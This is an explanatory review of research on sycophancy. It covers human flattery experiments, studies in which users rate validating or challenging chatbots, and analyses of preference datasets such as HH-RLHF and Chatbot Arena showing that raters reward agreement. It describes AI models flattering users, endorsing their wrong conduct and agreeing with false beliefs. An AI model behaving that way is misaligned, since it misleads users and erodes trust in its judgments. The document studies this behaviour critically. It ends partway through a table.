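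The researchers analysed data from 31 students. The right nucleus accumbens, a small brain region that responds to rewards, was more active after sincere feedback than after flattery. The students also said that sincere feedback pleased them more, and they liked the sincere face better. So they didn't simply prefer whichever face gave more compliments. However, activity in that brain region didn't differ significantly between either kind of praise and the row of Xs, which weakens the brain result.

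The students still rated the flattering face above the Xs, both on how pleased they were and on how much they liked the face. They valued praise even when they knew it was uninformative, although a row of Xs is a weak comparison. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking praise also favoured the flatterer more, relative to the sincere face, with a correlation of 0.42, which fits self-enhancement. But Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that their version of flattery lacked the usual social motives, so the students had little to be suspicious of.

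### Targets who distrust praise

People who are flattered aren't always trusting. In *Poisoned Praise*, Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018) led students to believe they were working with a partner, who didn't exist. They made some students the boss, with control over raffle money and bonus research credits, and others a subordinate or an equal. Each student wrote about how their personality resembled that of a cheetah, an elephant or a monkey, then received praise for the writing, supposedly from the partner.

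The analysis covered 121 students. Bosses discounted the praise more than the others did, giving more weight to outside causes, such as the partner wanting to be liked, relative to their own creativity or personality. They also saw more negative traits in the partner, such as being fake, than subordinates did.

A second experiment, with 140 students, included neutral feedback in which the partner called the essay "fine". Bosses discounted both praise and neutral feedback more than subordinates did, but they thought less of the partner than subordinates did only when the partner praised them. These results fit Campbell and Kirmani's, because people have an obvious reason to flatter a boss. They fit the plausibility explanation less well, because bosses felt more superior than the other students and so should have found praise easier to believe.

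Still, praise had some appeal for these students. On average, they attributed praise to their own qualities more than they did neutral feedback, and they felt more superior after receiving it. The experiment also compared bosses with subordinates, so it doesn't show that a boss would have liked the partner better without the compliment. Users have a little of a boss's power over an assistant, since their ratings can shape its training, but probably few of them see a compliment as an attempt to get a good rating.

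Shoppers can be just as wary. In a 2007 study by Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke, 102 students bought sunglasses at a campus kiosk. Clerks told some of them before the purchase, and others after it, that the sunglasses were great and suited them, and only chatted with a third group. Lorraine Chan's article quotes Dahl as saying that participants distrusted the clerk even when the compliment obviously served no sales motive. The researchers call this a "sinister attribution error", which means suspecting a bad motive without good reason.

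Main had already found signs of this in a thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (2004). Participants who judged a written scenario in the role of customers flattered after a purchase were more suspicious than the situation warranted. Real shoppers took even less account of the timing and reacted simply to whether the clerk had flattered them. In another experiment, the clerk's flattery followed a negative evaluation, which might have made it seem more honest, but shoppers responded only slightly better.

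The sunglasses study is a problem for any theory that says targets simply accept compliments. It counts least against the mental load explanation, provided that shoppers know salespeople's motives so well that they think of them without effort. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007) quotes Darke as saying that consumers are inclined to mistrust sales flattery before they enter a store. In a 2003 survey cited by Dahl, only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents.

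The study also compared flattered shoppers with unflattered ones, not with onlookers, who might have been even more suspicious. It measured trust with a questionnaire, which probably recorded considered opinions. Chan and Sengupta's participants were also critical of the department store when they had time to think, but many chose its coupon anyway. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest instead that the two studies conflict because people differ in how much they value praise for its own sake.

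Suspicion can also spread to other sources. Ray describes another paper by Darke, written with Robin Ritchie, in which a deceptive advertisement made people distrust later advertisements from other companies, even 24 hours afterwards. A user who catches one assistant praising a bad plan may similarly dismiss deserved praise from another.

### What each explanation implies for ratings

The evidence best supports a combination of self-enhancement and mental load. The writing task is hard to explain without self-enhancement, and Campbell and Kirmani's results are hard to explain without mental load. Reciprocity and plausibility have less direct support, though these experiments don't rule them out.

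A company that wants less flattery needs to know which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. If mental load is the cause, giving users time and quiet before they rate should be enough. If users want the praise to be true, extra time may change what they think of a compliment more than how much they like it. A warning about flattery helps only if users reflect before they rate. Someone who taps the thumbs-up button a second after reading a compliment probably hasn't reflected much, and the coupon experiment suggests that first reactions can determine what people choose even when they aren't rushed. Having someone other than the user rate the response should help under all four explanations, but to different degrees.

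| Explanation | A calm, unhurried user | A warning about flattery | A different rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Helps little, because the user still wants the praise to be true | Changes considered opinions but may leave the first reaction intact | Helps a lot, because the praise does nothing for the rater's self-esteem, though envy may make the rater too harsh |
| Mental load | Solves the problem | Helps, because the user no longer has to work out the motive | Helps only if the new rater is less busy than the user |
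| Reciprocity | Helps little, because the user still feels liked | Helps if it persuades the user that everyone gets the same praise | Helps a lot, because the rater owes the assistant nothing, though its kindness to the user may still impress them |
| Plausibility | Helps if the user spends the time checking the plan | Helps little if the user thinks this particular compliment is accurate | Helps unless the rater shares the user's high opinion of the plan |

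## Experiments in which people rate software that flatters them

In most of the experiments above, the flattery came from people or a clothes shop. To find out whether software gets the same response, researchers have had people use flattering or agreeable programs and then rate them. The rater is nearly always the person being flattered, so these studies are good evidence of what users reward, but much weaker evidence of whether an outsider would reward it too.

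### Early experiments with computers

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each person either praise presented as sincere, praise they knew had nothing to do with their performance, or generic feedback. Compared with those who got generic feedback, people who knew their praise was unrelated to their performance felt better, thought they had done better, and rated the interaction and the computer more favourably. They responded much like the people whose praise was presented as sincere.

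This matches Vonk's finding that students liked people whose compliments they didn't believe. But the computer experiment had about 14 people in each group, so it could only detect large effects. Later results were less clear. Researchers at Hiroshima University had 72 people play a quiz game with a computer and 60 play a game in which it guessed which animal they were thinking of. The computer was flattering, neutral or critical. People felt calmer with the flattering computer but didn't especially like it, though they liked the critical one less than the other two. Flattery also made no difference to whether they accepted the computer's suggestions or agreed to help update its database.

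Someone might choose a flattering reply over a critical one for two reasons. A user who picks reply A, which calls the meal-kit plan inspired, may enjoy the compliment, or may just dislike reading in reply B that every kit loses $2. A reward model can't distinguish these reasons, but they call for different remedies. Deleting the compliment from reply A would address only the first. To separate them, an experiment needs a third reply that neither praises nor criticises.

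### Hearing that you were in the right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants read about one of four conflicts and imagined being the person who described it. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong but OpenAI's GPT-4o had defended them. Participants then read a reply that either defended their conduct or told them they were in the wrong.

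In the third experiment, each participant recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

In all three experiments, participants rated the affirming replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming assistant more. In the live chats, they said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

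Participants rated the affirming replies higher, but those who received them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated it about 0.6 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale than the others did, and more than a point higher for moral trustworthiness. But affirmation raised the ratings even when the researchers controlled for the supposed author. This is some reason to think that findings about human flatterers also apply to software, at least when the person judging is the one being flattered.

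The replies in these experiments mostly endorsed what the user had done rather than complimenting the user, which counts as agreement with a choice in Ye and colleagues' scheme. But telling someone they behaved well in a quarrel is close to praising their character, so agreement is harder to separate from flattery here than when the user makes a factual claim.

### Imagining a conflict and having one

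Comparing the imagined and real conflicts is the nearest these experiments come to testing whether the rater has to be the real user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title covers one experiment of each kind, with 804 and 800 participants, and reports a 9% increase in rated quality in both. The journal version adds the second imagined-conflict experiment, with 801 participants, so the upper figure of 15% must come from there. In points on the seven-point scale, the estimates are:

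| Experiment | Who gave the rating | Increase in rated quality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, two styles of reply | People imagining they were the user | 0.64 | 0.30 to 0.97 |
| Imagined conflict, two supposed authors | People imagining they were the user | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.25 |
| Live chat | People discussing their own conflict | 0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |

The increase of 0.64 in the first row doesn't quite match the reported 9%, because it would be 9% only if the disapproving replies had scored about 7, the top of the scale. The 0.64 probably applies only to replies in a plain, machine-like style, while the 9% averages those with friendlier versions. Either way, people who only imagined the conflict preferred affirmation at least as much as people who had lived through one.

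This suggests that imagining yourself as the user may be enough to produce the preference. These participants had not quarrelled with anyone, and a reply defending a stranger's conduct gave them no reason to think better of themselves. If they still raised their ratings for it as much as real users did, a company that hires role-playing raters may get much the same preference for affirmation as it would from its users.

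Another possible explanation is that participants heard only the poster's side of the story, which may lead any reader to sympathise with the poster. They might have preferred the affirming reply just as much if the researchers had told them to judge it as outsiders. Cavazza and Guidetti's students, for instance, thought better of a politician who complimented farmers. If so, imagining themselves as the poster did not cause the preference, and ordinary third-party raters would share it. The Reddit users' verdicts on the original posts are weak evidence against this, since those users also heard only one side and still found the posters in the wrong. But they were judging the conduct, not a reply to it, and people who choose to use that forum may be unusually ready to condemn.

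People who imagined being the user reacted differently in some ways from real users. Affirmation raised participants' belief that they were in the right by about 2 points in the first imagined-conflict experiment, but by only about 1 point in the live chats. The published percentages imply that role-players who read a disapproving reply rated themselves at about 3.3 out of 7, clearly on the side of being wrong. Real users stayed at about 4.2 after eight rounds with an assistant instructed to treat their conduct as unacceptable. People presumably defend their own behaviour harder than a stranger's. So a role-playing rater may be easier to persuade that the user is wrong, but still give a lower mark to the reply that persuaded them.

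The matching 9% figures could also be partly a coincidence, because role-players read a single reply, while real users had a conversation in which they could argue back, and the conflicts were different. The role-players also had to write to the other person in the conflict before rating the reply, which probably made them take the user's perspective more fully than a line in a paid rater's instructions would.

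### Whether people reward agreement or punish criticism

Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies with disapproving ones. They had no neutral condition because, they explain, participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Their results could therefore come entirely from people disliking the disapproving replies.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral assistant. It was hard to make because language models tend to validate users even when not instructed to. The researchers had a model write an ordinary reply, then removed any validating language in a second step. The agreeable and neutral assistants had identical instructions about tone and format.

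In one of their studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of these assistants and rated the support they got. The agreeable assistant scored higher on emotional support, on making people feel valued and on giving them certainty, but had no significant advantage on practical advice or new perspectives. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had talked to the agreeable assistant would give the higher rating for feeling valued about 70% of the time and for advice about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

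In another study, by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with three assistants, labelled only A, B and C. One agreed with them, one was neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. The study's test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%.

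Shares like these could have a large effect on training. Suppose a company used them as preference data in the idealised model of RLHF, with all three styles equally common at the start and β set to 5. The trained assistant would then be agreeable about 97% of the time, although 45% of people chose another style. The example is only illustrative, since people were choosing a conversation partner rather than the better of two replies.

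People who chose the agreeable assistant were more likely than those who chose the neutral or challenging one to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. So people seem to have known roughly what each assistant was good for, and most chose the one that made them feel understood.

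Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, a quarter of whom used no AI. Participants rated how helpful each conversation had been, and they rated the agreeable assistant as more helpful than both the neutral and the challenging one. Companies often use the word "helpful" when they ask for ratings, but users can call a conversation helpful because it comforted them. Comfort apparently affects their answers less when they are asked about new information.

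These results show that people reward affirmation even when the alternative doesn't criticise them. Affirmation may matter less when the alternative is an ordinary assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement but stay respectful. A "soft" sycophantic version looked for reasons why the user might be right and criticised only gently. A "hard" version agreed even when the user was wrong. The baseline version had no instructions on these points.

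The researchers first tested how well each version stuck to the truth when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated that version on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
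| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the objective version clearly lower than the baseline and trusted it less. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline. The ratings aren't evidence that anyone knowingly preferred falsehoods, because the researchers measured accuracy on different questions from the ones people discussed.

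The experiment would not have detected a modest increase in ratings from extra sycophancy. Each version had about 50 raters, and the comparisons Naveed and Fain report have margins of error of around 0.3 of a point. Satisfaction with the baseline already averaged 4.41 out of 5, so it also had little room to rise.

Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed. Users may have disliked how the objective version phrased its disagreement, and a tactful version that disagreed just as often might have scored better. That explanation would be convenient for companies, because they can change an assistant's phrasing more easily than people's wish to be right.

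A second experiment by Naveed and Fain, with 198 people, tested whether the unpopular, objective version was more useful. Participants drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the assistants and revised them. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly. An automated grader scored the emails, and the task was easy enough that the drafts may have needed little improvement.

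Lee's Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed messages. The default model had about the same effect as the validating one on enjoyment and effort.

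In one large experiment, extra sycophancy lowered ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people make choices in ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants first stated their leaning. Before some of their decisions, they discussed the task with a chatbot, either a baseline version or one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The added instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62% to 77% and made its language more flattering in every task.

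Participants didn't know which version they had. They rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 of a point less useful and 0.03 of a point less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, a choice the researchers carried out for a random 1% of them. These differences are tiny, and the experiment could detect them only because it included about 10,000 conversations. For comparison, participants rated the newer of the two underlying models 0.18 of a point more useful than the older one. Still, the results rule out any sizeable gain in ratings from extra sycophancy in these tasks.

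Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing assistants may already be about as validating as users want, which would reconcile most of these experiments. Adding validation to an ordinary assistant makes it little or no more appealing, while removing validation, as Ibrahim and colleagues did to make their neutral version, makes it less appealing. Cheng and colleagues' affirming model also fits this explanation, because it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

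If this is right, companies that train on users' ratings should expect sycophancy to level off eventually, but they should expect ratings to fall when they try to reduce it. Current assistants would also be a misleading baseline, because companies have already trained them on human preferences. Their ordinary level of validation may be the level at which earlier raters stopped rewarding more.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Someone estimating a tax bill loses something when the chatbot leaves out half the arguments, and may notice, while someone who wants to hear that they treated a friend fairly has less use for the missing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is at stake. The meal-kit plan contains both a sum that the user could check and an idea that the user is proud of.

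### Compliments combined with agreement

Most of these experiments varied agreement and warmth together. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tried to separate them. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted its position to the user's or kept presenting both sides. The chatbot was also either complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral and professional. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale, answering questions such as whether it was pretending in order to please its users.

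| Tone | Chatbot adapts to the user's view | Chatbot keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with the user made the chatbot seem less authentic when it was complimentary and more authentic when it was neutral. Participants' trust followed the same pattern, to the extent that it depended on how authentic the chatbot seemed.

Participants' comments help to explain this. Among people whose chatbot both complimented and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Some people who used the neutral chatbot took its agreement as a sign that their arguments were strong. One man thought it had agreed because he "was making good points about the future of driverless cars".

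Campbell and Kirmani's work on salespeople would predict this. Users can explain agreement alone by assuming they are right, but a stream of compliments readily suggests that the assistant is trying to please them. A company that deletes phrases like "excellent point" from its assistant's replies could therefore make things worse, because users would find the remaining agreement more convincing.

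The evidence for this is fairly thin. The overall pattern is statistically significant (p = .033), but judging by the margins of error, neither the fall of 0.48 with compliments nor the rise of 0.38 without them is clearly different from zero. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for qualities such as being warm and complimentary, and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang report this difference as significant, although a gap that small with standard errors of 0.11 normally wouldn't be significant.

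The complimentary tone made the chatbot seem less authentic, but it also gave people a stronger sense of dealing with someone sociable. That sense went with greater trust and more interest in using the chatbot again, so compliments affected trust in two opposing ways. A user may suspect an assistant of flattery and still press the thumbs-up button, much as Chan and Sengupta's participants took the flattering store's coupon.

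Cheng and colleagues found something similar in the first of their imagined-conflict experiments, where some replies had a friendly, human-like style. Affirmation made the plain assistant seem about 0.6 of a point more moral and honest, but the friendly style removed nearly all of that gain. The style did not significantly change how much affirmation improved the quality ratings. People seem to have become a little more doubtful about the assistant's character without rating its replies lower.

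### Whether users notice

If users recognised sycophancy and disliked it, their ratings would correct the problem without the need for different raters. Rathje, Ye and colleagues studied this in three experiments on political topics, with 3,285 people and four language models (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants gave their views on an issue such as gun control, then talked to a chatbot that validated those views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions.

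PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that validation made the conversations enjoyable, and quotes the researchers' conclusion about people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". People who don't notice the bias can't correct for it, and will sincerely report that the agreeable chatbot was better.

In written comments, Cheng and colleagues' participants used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for the affirming assistant as for the disapproving one. Many presumably thought they had been right all along, which fits the plausibility explanation. If so, asking users to reward objectivity wouldn't help much, because they would call whichever reply they agreed with objective.

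But some users do notice when software flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects ChatGPT users' accounts of how they spotted flattery. Many pointed to stock openings such as "Perfect" or "Absolutely phenomenal question". Others compared ChatGPT's answers with those of earlier versions or consulted other sources. Some pretended to be a second person to see how ChatGPT would respond, which meant they were briefly not the target. However, people who write about flattery online have already noticed it, so their accounts don't show how many users do.

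These findings are consistent with each other if people mostly notice obvious flattery. Users can spot the word "phenomenal" or a chatbot that praises everything. They have far more difficulty spotting one-sided agreement in a calm tone, because the reply doesn't show what the assistant left out. The user with the meal-kit plan may recognise "inspired" as flattery but not realise that a reply full of marketing tips should have mentioned the $2 loss.

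### The missing observers

None of these experiments had outsiders read someone else's conversation with an assistant and rate the assistant. No experiment that did so has turned up, though one may exist. Du and colleagues say the success of flattery between people depends on how both the target and any observers see it. These experiments with software measured only the responses of targets and the ratings of people who imagined being targets.

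Without observers, we cannot tell how much of the preference for sycophantic replies comes from being the person addressed. Cheng and colleagues' live chats give only the first term of the target-observer gap, an increase of 0.46 of a point among targets. If outsiders who read the same chats also rated the affirming assistant 0.46 higher, the gap would be zero, and replacing users with outsiders would make no difference. The published experiments are compatible with that result, but also with outsiders showing no preference, in which case the whole effect would come from the user's position.

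An observer group would be easy to add, since researchers already have the conversations and would only need strangers to read and rate them, but the experiment might need many more people. In the live chats, 800 participants were enough to estimate the users' preference for affirmation to within about 0.2 of a point either way. If observers had no such preference, adding 800 of them would very probably reveal the gap between the two groups. But if observers' preference were half as strong as the users', the gap would be 0.23 of a point. The same experiment would then detect it less than half the time, and a reliable test would need around 4,700 people in total.

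## What existing preference datasets reward

Published preference datasets already contain hundreds of thousands of choices between AI replies. If raters judging replies addressed to them picked validating ones more often than outside raters did, we might be able to see this in the existing data without running a new experiment. We would need to know who the raters were, and papers that reuse a dataset don't always describe its raters accurately.

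### Who wrote the messages and who rated the replies

| Dataset | Who wrote the messages | Who rated the replies | Rater's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | Addressed user |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | The same visitors | Addressed user |
| Community Alignment | Mostly the annotators, it appears | Annotators in five countries | Mostly addressed user |
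| PRISM | Recruited participants | The same participants | Addressed user |
| InstructGPT | Mostly OpenAI's customers | Contractors | Mostly third party |

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, published in 2022, has one half for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how it was collected. In both halves, the crowdworkers who compared the assistant's replies were the people it was addressing. For the helpful half, they asked for help with any task that could be done in text, such as editing a document or discussing a plan. At each turn, they saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

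According to Bai and colleagues, the crowdworkers who chose between replies had written the requests themselves, but later papers make this hard to see. Anthropic's own summary in *Constitutional AI* (2022) mentions that a crowdworker labelled the better response, but not who wrote the helpfulness prompts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, says that crowdworkers chose replies "as if they had written the requests", which implies that they were only playing the role of the requester.

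Bhattacharjee and colleagues also call the crowdworkers' role "simulated", which is fair in one sense, since someone paid to think of things to ask an assistant may not care much about the answers. The group was also small, and at one stage about 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website of the same name where anyone can ask whatever they like, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, whom the researchers expected to be mainly hobbyists and AI researchers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors can also vote for a tie or say that both replies are bad, and that they learn the models' names only after voting. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a famous brand,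 but they still see any compliments in the replies.

The datasets that researchers have searched for sycophancy come almost entirely from people who rated replies to their own messages. The only human third-party raters in the table are the contractors for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, who mostly ranked replies to other people's messages. None of the analyses below includes their rankings.

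### Predicting choices from the features of a reply

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, carried out an influential early analysis. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpful half of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, friendly or concise the replies were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to work out how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices:

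$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. The regression estimates each feature's weight, α. If two replies differ only in that A matches the user's beliefs, the other terms are zero and the prediction depends only on the weight for matching beliefs.

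The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs left out of its training data. A large reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the 23 features captured most of what that model had learned. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. Truthfulness also increased a reply's predicted chance of winning.

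No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, though training can enlarge even an advantage that small.

The regression doesn't show that raters rewarded sycophancy, because a reply can match a user's belief when the belief is true. If a user correctly writes that they lose $2 on every meal kit, a reply that agrees is also correct. The features may also overlap in ways that a regression can't fully separate.

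In a second test, Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on this dataset. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space, and for each one compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user against replies that corrected the user. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. However, the bare corrections were as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", so they may have scored lower because they were unhelpful. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

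The researchers also showed these replies to crowdworkers who were not the user with the mistaken belief. The workers usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so a persuasive falsehood could fool them even if it didn't flatter them. Some of the reward for agreeing with a false belief would therefore remain even if no rater were the person being flattered.

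### Preferred and rejected answers to personal questions

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for behaviour closer to flattery. It defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's self-image too much, and it measured three forms in preference data: validating the user's emotions, making gentle suggestions instead of giving clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. GPT-4o marked whether each reply showed the behaviour.

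They examined replies to 1,445 requests for personal advice from PRISM, UltraFeedback and data from LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena. About two-thirds of the requests came from PRISM. UltraFeedback supplied only 99, which limits the influence of data that Chiang and colleagues describe as a synthetic approximation of human preferences. They also took 10,000 pairs from a fourth source, HH-RLHF. The first figure in each cell is the share of preferred replies that showed the behaviour, and the second is the share of rejected replies that did.

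| Source | Emotional validation | Indirect advice | Accepting the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice requests | 38% / 33% | 58% / 54% | 18% / 19% |
| HH-RLHF, both halves | 5% / 4% | 47% / 41% | 55% / 55% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful half | 4% / 4% | 45% / 51% | 79% / 60% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless half | 6% / 4% | 49% / 31% | 31% / 49% |

In the first two rows, preferred replies were significantly more validating and more indirect, but the differences were small. Emotional validation was more common among preferred replies, by 5 points for advice requests and about 1 point in HH-RLHF.

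Splitting HH-RLHF into its helpful and harmless halves weakens the result further. In the helpful half, where workers were asking for help, preferred replies were no more validating than rejected ones, and they were more direct. The overall difference comes from the harmless half, where workers were trying to get the assistant to misbehave. Cheng and colleagues think many of the preferred replies there were refusals. A polite refusal can be both sympathetic and indirect, so these figures are weak evidence about whether people reward an assistant for flattering them.

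The large difference in framing in the helpful half, 79% against 60%, is also less alarming than it looks, because the scoring doesn't separate accepting a harmless premise from accepting a harmful one. An assistant that explains how to boil an egg counts as accepting the user's view that boiling an egg is a sensible goal. For PRISM and UltraFeedback, the researchers also compared the highest-scoring reply to each message with the lowest-scoring one. These replies can differ in accuracy and detail as well as warmth, and accuracy and detail may have mattered most to raters.

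### Checking whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues addressed this problem by first judging what the user said, then judging the replies. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 18,060, 12,759 and 10,964 examples respectively.

A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then gave each claim one of seven labels. The examples here adapt them to the meal-kit plan:

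| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | "I lose $2 on every kit" |
| Partially valid | True but missing something important | "Buying in bulk will cut my costs" |
| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | "If I sell enough kits at a loss, I'll make a profit" |
| Unsupported | Could be tested, but lacks good evidence | "Meal kits improve students' grades" |
| Contested | Informed people disagree | "It's better to start a business young" |
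| Religious or value-based | Evidence can't settle it | "Feeding people is the noblest work" |
| Unverifiable | Concerns the user's own experience | "My boss has never appreciated me" |

The grader also scored how far each reply agreed with the user, on a scale of strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutral (3), omission (4), implicit validation (5) and explicit validation (6). Reply B, which points out the $2 loss, would get a 0 for its response to the claim about profit. A reply that called the claim correct would get a 6. One that went straight to marketing tips would probably get a 4 for leaving out the loss or a 5 for proceeding as if the plan made sense.

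This score measures agreement, whether or not it is deserved. A separate yes-or-no flag combines the score with the validity label to mark inappropriate agreement, where the assistant should have challenged the claim but didn't. Another flag marks inappropriate pushback, where the assistant challenged a claim it should have accepted.

In one check of the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 replies for inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched the majority label on 92%. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged a reply that the majority did not, so the grader probably overestimates how common inappropriate agreement is.

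Judging which of two replies is more validating was harder. When the team repeated the grading of HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena with two other models, any two graders gave the same answer (A, B or equal) for only 54 to 61% of pairs of replies. If the errors are mostly random, they are more likely to hide a real preference for validation than to create a false one.

### How to compute an agreeability gap

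The agreeability gap is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply is the more validating one, minus the percentage in which it is the less validating one. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply is more validating in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, and the two replies score the same in the other 39.6%. The gap is therefore 10.6 percentage points.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more validating | Equal | Preferred reply less validating | Gap | More validating reply's share of wins, without ties |
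|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Raters in Community Alignment chose one of four replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore compared the chosen reply with each of the other three, which gave 32,891 pairs.

The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows that when two replies differed in how validating they were, the more validating one won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. HH-RLHF has a bigger gap (10.6 versus 8.6) only because fewer of its pairs tied on validation. Ties depend on what the models wrote, not on what the raters liked, so the bigger gap is no evidence that the crowdworkers were more susceptible to validation than Arena's visitors.

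The order of HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena also varies by grader. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader, the gap was 7.1 in HH-RLHF and 10.2 in Chatbot Arena. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 9.2 in both. Community Alignment had the smallest gap with all three graders, at no more than 3.4.

### Whether raters rewarded agreement that users didn't deserve

Many of the positive gaps come from claims that deserved agreement:

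| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

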